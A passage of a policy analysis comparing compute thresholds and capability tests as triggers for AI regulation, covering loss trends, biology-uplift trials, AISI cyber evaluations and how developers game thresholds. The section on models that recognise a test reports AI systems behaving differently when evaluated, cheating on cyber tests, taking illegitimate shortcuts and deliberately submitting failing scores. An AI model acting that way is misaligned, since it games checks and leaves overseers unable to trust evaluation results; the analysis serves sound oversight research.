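*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If the scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the frontier has been rising by 16.6 points a year, the 22-point difference is about 16 months of progress.

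The same shift appears across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to those models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning.

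This evidence weakens the case for a law that counts only pre-training compute. It weakens the case for the EU and Californian rules less, because they also count reinforcement learning. Their totals are misleading only if an operation of reinforcement learning adds more ability than an operation of pre-training. It probably did early on, when companies had done little reinforcement learning, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much more without knowing how many operations separated GPT-4o from o3.

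### Help from running time, larger models and narrow data

Inference compute is a harder problem, because the developer can add it after training. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. Repeated attempts only help if the user can recognise a success. This is often easy in hacking, where the break-in works or it doesn't, and very hard in biology, where checking each answer may take weeks in a laboratory. So extra inference compute probably weakens a training-compute threshold more for cyberattacks than for pathogens.

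Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 by making repeated attempts, reasoning for longer or combining several answers. If so, inference alone could give a model well below the European threshold the abilities of one at the American threshold. These figures are illustrative, and a factor of 100 is unlikely to hold for every kind of task. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference might need large computing clusters, which governments could monitor.

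Models can also learn from the output of larger ones. If a developer fine-tuned a model like Kimi K2 on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers, the formula for training compute gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^10, or about 1.9 × 10^21 operations, which is 0.06 per cent of what the original training took. The fine-tuned model wouldn't gain all of the stronger model's abilities, but its total training compute would barely reflect the ones it did gain.

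Heim and Koessler estimate that specialised biological models need about a hundredth of the compute, so a compute trigger misses them from the start. Neither slower progress nor better accounting would close this gap.

### The break in OpenAI's loss record

In January 2025, Caputo pointed to growing evidence that pre-training was "hitting a wall", partly because developers were running short of good text. OpenAI's figures partly support this for that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but then dropped.

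*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data, with a break between them, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

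OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76, down from GPT-4's 0.91. That drop would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes one year at the new rate. Steady growth in compute can't explain the faster decline, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

OpenAI must have used much more compute, used it much better, or both. The record doesn't show which, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka asks for the same plot with training operations on the horizontal axis.

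The two explanations have opposite consequences for a fixed threshold. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by 0.1, a fall of 0.156 a year means that effective compute grows 36-fold a year. If all of that growth comes from extra hardware, new models are further above the threshold than earlier models, and the compute needed for a given ability hasn't changed. If hardware grows only fourfold, better methods supply the other factor of 9, and an ability that once needed 10^26 operations needs 1.1 × 10^25 after one year instead of two.

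A LessWrong user, gw (2026), takes a position in between in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. That would make the break a one-off recovery. This explanation fits the long flat stretch before the break, and it would be rash to project the new rate forward for years without ruling it out.

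The measurement is open to question. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 4 to 10 times depending on how the trend is fitted, and Anthropic's loss curve shows a less distinct change. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact, and a separate worry that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Critics also object that newer models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov found much the same result with web text as with code, which counts against this last objection, at least for open models.

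Strangely, OpenAI's loss plunged in 2026 while the ECI and METR's own capability index both stayed on trend. The opposite happened from 2024 to 2025, when ability accelerated while OpenAI's loss barely moved. Techkoll reports a tentative explanation from three METR researchers, that models also differ in how well they use long answers and that OpenAI's models have relied on this skill to varying degrees. If so, ability can improve faster or slower than loss would predict for a year or more. A regulator who relied on loss alone would have missed the reasoning models.

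### How many models will cross

As the largest training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more developers each year even if no new ones appear. The projection below assumes that the largest run took 5 × 10^25 operations in mid-2024, the midpoint of Heim and Koessler's range on a linear scale, and that the fourfold yearly growth continues.

| | Mid-2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
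| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^28 |
| Who crosses 10^25 | developers up to 5 times behind the leader | up to 160 times behind | up to 2,600 times behind |
| Who crosses 10^26 | nobody | up to 16 times behind | up to 260 times behind |

In the public counts given earlier, no reported model was above 10^26 in July 2024, and tens of models were approaching 10^25 in April 2026. These counts are patchy but point the same way. Cost will do little to limit the number of models. If chips keep improving at the rate Heim and Koessler found, the compute for a 10^25 training run will cost about $1.6 million at the end of 2028, and the compute for a 10^26 run will cost about $16 million.

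By then the EU threshold would cover many companies that are far behind the frontier. Whether that is a failure depends on what their models can do. If better methods have made it cheap to train models with last year's dangerous abilities, a regulator should look at some of these companies.

### Raising, lowering or indexing the threshold

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. This makes sense if the threshold is mainly meant to detect new capabilities, but not if it is meant to track existing ones as they come to require less compute.

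Barnett, by contrast, argues that under a ban on training above a compute threshold, the threshold must come down once a developer could train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. It can't keep falling forever, because a single chip could eventually do work that now takes thousands. Performing 10^26 operations takes 26,000 H100 chips about 90 days. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, one H100 could do the equivalent work in 90 days after a little over nine years. At a factor of 60 a year, that would be possible after two and a half years.

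An index would move the threshold automatically, but Ansari points out that the AI Act contains no formula for one. A formula could follow the largest training run, which would keep the number of covered models fairly steady, or it could follow efficiency, which would keep the covered level of ability steady. No single index can do both, because the first would raise the threshold and the second would lower it. Starting from 10^26, a threshold tied to a frontier that grows fourfold a year reaches 1.6 × 10^27 after two years. One that falls by a factor of 3 a year reaches 1.1 × 10^25, which is 144 times lower.

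A law could use both thresholds, requiring thorough testing above the rising one and a cheap automated screen above the falling one. The rising threshold is easy to calculate if developers report their compute, but the falling one depends on how fast efficiency improves. Estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and after two years the highest and lowest differ by a factor of 400. Having an official reset the falling threshold every year from test results would be safer than writing a rate into the statute.

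Adding inference to the compute count would do little to show what a model can do. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. If Kimi K2 made 300 attempts at a problem and wrote 100,000 tokens each time, it would use about 2 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of its training compute. Counting all users' inference would mostly measure popularity, because a service that generated a trillion tokens a day with Kimi K2 would pass 10^25 operations in about five months whether or not anyone used it for anything difficult. It makes more sense to leave inference out of the trigger and allow the model a generous amount of it during the review.

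Pachocki proposes comparing developers by loss and basing shared safety limits on it. Loss reflects better data and methods, which a count of operations does not, and a developer can measure it before release. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data but stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica, drawing on the same reply, adds that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

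That objection is weaker against a review trigger than against a cap, since a company would gain only an exemption from testing. The more serious problem is that loss is hard to compare across models. Mowshowitz notes that different tokenizers and datasets give different scores, so a legal threshold would need one secret test text and a standard way of scoring it. Until those exist, loss could supplement compute at a few cooperative companies but not replace it.

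### The missing measurement

The dispute would mostly end if somebody published, for each dangerous ability, the smallest amount of training compute used by any model that has it. That figure would have to include reinforcement learning, and testers would have to give every model the same generous amount of inference compute. Suppose the smallest figure for a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen was 3 × 10^26 operations. If the smallest figure was still above 10^26 a year later, the American threshold would be working. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations passed the same test within months, both thresholds would have failed for that ability.

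The AI Office already has part of the data, because developers above 10^25 must report their compute and signatories of the code of practice send in their test results. It gets no comparable data on models below the threshold, where the critics expect the failures, but it could test some itself. If it tested 60 randomly chosen models between 10^24 and 10^25 and none showed the ability, it could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 5 per cent of models in that range have it. The tests would cost $120,000 at the $2,000 per automated screen assumed earlier. A random sample could still miss a rare exception, so the Office should also test the strongest models in that range.

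## Whether dangerous capabilities can be measured before release

A capability trigger works only if testers can test for the capability before release. They can now show fairly convincingly that a model has certain dangerous abilities, especially in hacking. They find it much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a law that exempts models with reassuring test results relies on their being able to do so.

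### Scores and uplift

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes correctly. Uplift, which Anthropic estimated for Claude Opus 4, is how much more people accomplish with a model than without it. A model that answers 90% of virology questions correctly may still give novices little uplift if most of them fail because they contaminate their samples.

Language models can greatly improve novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with only the internet got about 5 per cent of biology problems right, while those who also had a language model got more than 17 per cent. The one exception was a benchmark of long written answers on virology, where the two groups scored about the same.

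In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, and the other group of 77 also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

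Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

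The result does not show that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 640 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. This one already took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. Many participants also used the models poorly (40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture), and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

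The trial was also slow compared with the pace of model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while participants were still in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after the last session. No government could make each release wait for a study like this. Such a study is better used to calibrate faster tests, by measuring how much a given benchmark gain helps people doing laboratory work. On this evidence, benchmarks overstate how much untrained people gain.

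### A network attack in 32 steps

Tests of hacking are more realistic, because hacking itself takes place on a computer. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered this model so dangerous that it started a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time. No model had completed any tasks at that level before April 2025. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each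 limited to 100 million tokens. It finished the attack in three and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but that its performance against good defences was still unknown. The model also failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the office computers that came first, so the failure revealed almost nothing about its skill with industrial equipment.

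Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's cyber capabilities, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. But similar scores are just as compatible with both models being dangerous. Benchmarks are good at ranking models, but a legal cut-off also needs a link between the score and the damage an attacker could do.

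### Why a failed task proves little

A test measures what a model does under the conditions the tester chose. If the instructions are clumsy, the tools are basic or the budget is small, the result understates what a patient attacker could get the same model to do. Testers call bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and it is never complete.

AISI's results show how much test conditions affect measured capability. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits models to simple tools and 2.5 million tokens per task on one set of cyber tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Under the token limit, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, without retraining the model or finding a better prompt, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

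Models can also improve without a change of name. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step attack in six attempts out of ten instead of three, and the industrial attack in three out of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck, but the first success against the industrial range also suggests that the model improved. Small samples make negative results uncertain too. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and at that rate an attacker with a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed.

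Evaluators can also run out of hard tasks. Only six tasks in AISI's set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the limit. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's ability. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment may well have been right, but it relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, so regulators would have had no test result to use under a statute that required one.

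Scores can be too high as well. AISI has caught models cheating in its cyber tests and treats the rate it detected as a minimum. A company may also have trained its model on the benchmark, deliberately or not. These errors are easier to correct than scores that are too low, because an examiner can read the record of a supposed break-in and see whether it happened, but can't tell from the record of a failure what the model could have done with another week.

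### Models that recognise a test

All this assumes that the model is trying. Models increasingly notice that they are in a test, and some then behave differently.

In 2025 there were signs that AI models could recognize when they were being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that internal signals in Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, could separate test prompts from real ones. Existing safety tests looked artificial by the same measure. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within months.

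The highest figure so far, from December 2026, comes from a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to Phoenix's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering this does not mean the model acted on it. In Anthropic's audit, a judge model linked test recognition to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains with some justification that Anthropic hardly estimated whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

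Testers also cannot rely on a model's output to show when it has identified a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 per cent of tests but disclosed this in 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests but disclosed this more often.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1. peralice chose the setting most likely to show an effect and calls the work very tentative, so the size of the drop shouldn't carry much weight.

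In the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong explanation shifted results in the opposite direction from a correct one. So recognizing a test can distort a model's result in either direction, and a regulator can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount.

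Most of this research concerns how models behave, whereas a capability trigger depends on what they can do. The narrower worry for capability tests is that a model might do badly on purpose. IAPS describes a case in which a model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score. Nobody knows how common this is in serious tests of dangerous abilities, and it may be rare.

Even so, the possibility that a model recognises a test and holds back makes every pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose 10 models in 100 have a dangerous ability, and a test flags 9 of them along with 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Of the 82 models that pass, 1 is dangerous. If some of the dangerous models recognise the test and hold back, so that it flags only 5 of them, then 5 of the 86 that pass are dangerous. The share of passing models that are dangerous rises from about 1 per cent to 6 per cent, and evaluators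 could not tell this from the results. A model that does break into the network has still shown that it can, whether or not it thought it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that the problem gets harder to detect as models become more capable.

### Days, tokens and staff

Testers could reduce many of these errors with more time, but they often get less. Some told Axios that they had only days with a new model where they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Testers also often share a single access point, and the developer caps how much they can use it.

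Such a cap can rule out a good test. AISI budgeted a billion tokens for its ten attempts at the 32-step attack. If four groups equally shared an access point that allowed 200,000 tokens a minute, each would need two weeks to use a billion tokens, and that would cover only one simulation of one kind of danger. The White House arrangement gives the government at most 30 days.

Testing is also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients wanted a harder cyber benchmark built on unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can sell for $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, so the $200,000 assumed earlier for a full set of tests may be much too low for the strongest models, though it could be about right for the rest.

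Testers' access to models mostly depends on developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI, widely regarded as a world leader in this work, had no power to require access.

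AISI has limited capacity. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or roughly 15 a year. If 40 models a year passed the EU's compute threshold, the AI Office would have to work almost three times as fast as AISI to examine them all. The AI Office has had the power to test models itself only since August. CAISI also seems to be short of staff and expertise, since OpenAI's blueprint would postpone mandatory testing until CAISI had enough of both.

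Testing itself is also dangerous. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after one of the summer's incidents and was not ready to resume most of its testing until around 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). It has since restricted agents' internet access, which it had allowed because an attacker would have it. The restriction was clearly necessary, but it may make some tests less realistic. If CAISI had to pause testing in the same way, the deadline rule in OpenAI's blueprint would let developers release untested models.

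### Margins, outside testers and repeated tests

Defenders of capability triggers accept most of this and propose ways to work with imperfect tests.

A safety margin is the simplest option, but somebody has to choose its size, and the pace of progress keeps changing. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Task length would grow by about 70 per cent in six months at the first rate and about 140 per cent at the second, so a margin based on the November estimate would have looked too small three months later. A margin also can't help with a test the model has already mastered, since nobody knows how far its ability exceeds the top score.

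Outside testing addresses a separate worry, that developers have reasons to test weakly. The testers' independence depends on the terms they work under. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release without payment, using ordinary remote access and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a statute shouldn't depend on a company's restraint, and it could easily prohibit such vetoes.

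*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four levels of assurance. It places the best current practice at level one and recommends that the leading companies move in the near term to level two, which gives auditors more access to confidential information. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at level four, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level three or four. When a system is described as "independently tested" today, an outsider has therefore checked some things and taken the developer's word for others.

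Outsiders with deeper access can address the problem of models recognizing tests by examining a model's internal signals as well as its answers, and by making tests harder to tell from ordinary work. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment, and Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, checked whether models could distinguish such tests from real use. This work probably has to be permanent, since each generation of models is better at noticing tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that several properties that make models easy to oversee were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

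Repeated testing can detect capabilities that a model gains after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A full test every month, at $200,000 each, would cost $2.4 million a year per model, which OpenAI could easily afford but which would ruin a small developer. Retesting only after specified events, such as a new version, new tools or a much larger token budget, would cost less and catch most of the important gains. If a model's weights are openly available, though, the public can only learn from a later test which dangers it already faces.

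Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks the debate focuses on the wrong moment. He argues that a capable and misaligned model could do harm during training or the developer's own tests, so outsiders should start testing before either is finished. This is a good argument for holding the first test earlier, but doing so doesn't make the test more accurate, and a half-trained model is a poor guide to the finished one.

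### Who has to prove what

When a test is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The error ranges for Claude Opus 4 were so wide that neither a government trying to prove the model dangerous nor a developer trying to prove it safe would have succeeded. Anthropic in effect put the burden on itself and added the stronger safeguards.

Under a rule that puts the burden on developers, a company would have to argue that its model is acceptably safe, using evidence that others can challenge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes roughly this form. It divides the case on misalignment into eight claims, the first being that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists weaknesses, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. This format is much more useful than a table of scores because readers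 can see which claim would have to fail for the conclusion to fail.

Developers can bear the burden of proving a model safe without much hardship if failing to do so leads only to a longer review or stronger safeguards. The government can bear the burden of proof when it wants to block a release. Placing that burden on developers would raise two serious problems if failure kept a product off the market. No developer could prove that a model could never help with a weapon, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban. Small companies also can't afford to write reports of this length, though large ones can. Both problems are much less serious when failure only prolongs the review or adds safeguards.

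### Evidence fit for a statute

Since tests are better at finding abilities than at excluding them, a law should ask different things of each result. One well-documented success on a realistic task should be enough to trigger a duty, provided that an examiner has confirmed that the model didn't cheat. A result that *exempts* a model from the duty should have to meet stricter conditions:

- The tester used the model without its safeguards, with tools and a budget at least as good as a plausible attacker's, and results had stopped improving as the budget grew.
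- The test still had tasks that the model could not do.
- The upper end of the error range, and not just the average, was below the cut-off.
- Somebody with access to the model's internals had checked whether it recognised the test and whether that affected the score.
- Studies with people had established roughly what the score means for real attackers.
- The result applies only to the version tested and expires when the developer changes it substantially.

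AISI's cyber evaluation would easily satisfy the rule for triggering a duty, because Mythos Preview took over the simulated network three times. The network had no defenders, which affects how much danger the result implies but not whether the model could do it. The same evaluation would not justify an exemption, because AISI expected results to keep improving with a budget above 100 million tokens.

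The laboratory trial comes close to supporting an exemption. Its upper estimate for a typical task is a 2.6-fold increase in success, just above the 2.5 cut-off for acceptable risk in the earlier invented example. But the trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, and stronger models had replaced them before the results came out. No published biology test meets all six conditions for a new frontier model in December 2026. A law could still use capability as a trigger today if it required review of any model without adequate evidence.

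## How each trigger can be gamed

Every trigger gives developers a reason to game it. A developer that fears the result of a capability test, for example, has a reason to test less thoroughly. Crossing a legal threshold costs money, so some companies will stop just short of it, and others will cross it but present themselves as below it. This matters less if the cheapest way to stay under the threshold also makes the system less dangerous.

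### Who stops short

Suppose mandatory review costs a developer $3 million in testing and delay. A small company plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU threshold. Cutting the run to 9.9 × 10^24 would make the model slightly worse and lose $500,000 in sales, so the company would save $2.5 million overall. A leading laboratory planning a run of 1.6 × 10^27 operations would have to give up more than 99 per cent of its compute to get below the threshold. Companies near the threshold therefore have the most reason to game it, and some gaming is tolerable in a law aimed at the leading laboratories if they are far above it.

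Developers also have more reason to game a trigger when it imposes a heavier duty. California requires so little of frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue that its duties are hardly worth avoiding, but developers would have good reason to avoid a two-month wait for official approval.

### Forty-nine employees

The best measurements of how firms respond to a threshold come from France, where labour law requires firms with 50 or more employees to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47 and 2 per cent of firms with 52. They estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and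 that crossing the threshold is profitable only for firms that will grow to about 59 employees.

Their main figures use the headcounts that companies declared on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, 2022) recounted the employees from payroll records, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Many of the firms that declared 49 employees actually had more. About half of the firms with just under 50 real employees declared too few, and at 50 the share jumped to about 70 per cent. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, firms with 51 left out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as careless counting.

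Under-reporting headcount let firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25 to 60 per cent once the headcount declared on their tax returns passed 49, but hardly changed when the real headcount passed 50. An error in the payroll records could bring a heavy fine, while an error in the tax-return headcount carried no penalty, and unions looking for firms without a council could usually see only the tax-return figure.

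The studies differ on how much growth the law prevented. Garicano and colleagues get similar estimates from payroll data, because their method relies more on the shortage of larger firms than on the spike. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-reported grew about as fast as the others, and they warn that such cost estimates assume firms complied when they often didn't. The more useful finding for a review trigger is that companies misreported the number nobody checked, while the government already held a more accurate one.

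### Cars that were clean in the laboratory

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, on top of a multi-billion-dollar settlement over the cars themselves.

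Less blatant cases are harder to punish. In July 2026 the English High Court ruled on claims by about 1.6 million people against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault-Nissan and other manufacturers. Both sides had agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test limits on the road. *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) explains that the claimants could not win merely by showing that emissions controls worked less well outside the test. They had to show that a device sensed the test and that somebody intended it to behave differently when it did. Most claims failed, though the court found against a coolant device in some Mercedes cars and a fuel-injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën ones.

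A capability law drafted the same way would have an even larger gap. An AI model may detect a test and perform below its ability even if nobody at the company intended it, so the company would not breach a rule that requires intent. It would be safer to base the duty on what the model can do in ordinary use and to let examiners vary the test.

### The six triggers compared

**Opinion-shaping capacity.** China's trigger gives a company a reason to describe its service as closed to the public. If the company actually limits the service to a few business clients, its influence on public opinion falls, which is the law's purpose, though a client could still use the model to attack a network. If anyone can join the "business" service by ticking a box, the service is still public, and an official can discover that by trying to sign up.

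A company can stay below a user threshold by limiting its audience or by splitting it across several products. Limiting the audience reduces the harms that grow with it, but splitting it doesn't. Five companion apps with 90,000 monthly users each would all stay under China's threshold of 100,000, although together they could do as much harm as one app with 450,000. A company might also stop requiring accounts so that it has no reliable count to report. That could increase the danger by making it harder to notice when a particular user is in trouble.

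**Domain of use.** Relabelling the product is probably the easiest way to game any of the triggers. A vendor whose software ranks job applicants can call it a tool for organising applications, and the applicants face the same errors as before. The risk falls only if the vendor makes the product refuse the listed use. The European Commission's draft guidelines partly address this by taking advertising into account as well as the terms of service, but they still rely mostly on how the provider presents the product.

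**Training compute.** A developer can under-report its compute without changing the model, and the EU's 30 per cent margin of error makes a small understatement hard to prove. It can also obtain ability from sources that the count leaves out, such as a larger teacher model (distillation). *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from the Institute for Law & AI, lists distillation among the developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete. Even if the developer really does use less compute, only a large cut makes the model noticeably weaker. At the illustrative rate used earlier, where ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.1, cutting a run by 10 per cent raises the loss by less than 0.005, while the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 0.08.

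**Dangerous capabilities.** Developers may be tempted to test weakly, with poor tools, a small budget or little persistence. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, suggested in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that laboratories could try to "game" the benchmarks that regulation depends on. Weak testing doesn't reduce the danger, and it hides it from the developer's own staff. But the honest way to stay under a capability threshold is to build a model without the dangerous ability, for example by leaving the relevant material out of its training, which is what the law is meant to encourage.

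Companies don't always give in to the temptation. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model, which it was about to release broadly, had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI said that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cyber abilities at first. This is weaker evidence of how companies would act under a statute, because OpenAI set the threshold itself and decided what would follow from crossing it.

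**Size of the developer.** A company can get under a size threshold by splitting up, or by moving its revenue or spending into a separate firm, while the models, staff and dangers stay the same. It could also spend much less on AI, but that would slow it down, and few companies would do that to avoid a review.

| Trigger | Moves that leave the danger unchanged | Moves that reduce it |
|---|---|---|
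| Opinion-shaping capacity | calling an open service a business product | really closing it to the public, though only for harms to public opinion |
| Users | dividing the audience, or not counting it | limiting the audience, though only for harms that grow with it |
| Domain of use | renaming the use | making the product refuse the use |
| Training compute | under-reporting, or relying on compute that the law doesn't count | training a much smaller model |
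| Dangerous capabilities | testing weakly | building a model without the ability |
| Size of the developer | splitting the company | spending much less on AI |

For catastrophic risk, the choice is mainly between compute and capability, which have opposite weaknesses. A developer who actually keeps a model below a capability threshold makes it safer, but an outsider will struggle to tell whether a model that scores below the threshold lacks the capability or was tested half-heartedly. Staying below a compute threshold may add almost no safety, but lying about compute is risky because a large training run leaves evidence such as electricity bills, rental contracts and a building full of chips. This is another reason to use compute to decide whose models must be tested and to have someone other than the developer test them.

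### Keeping a model in-house

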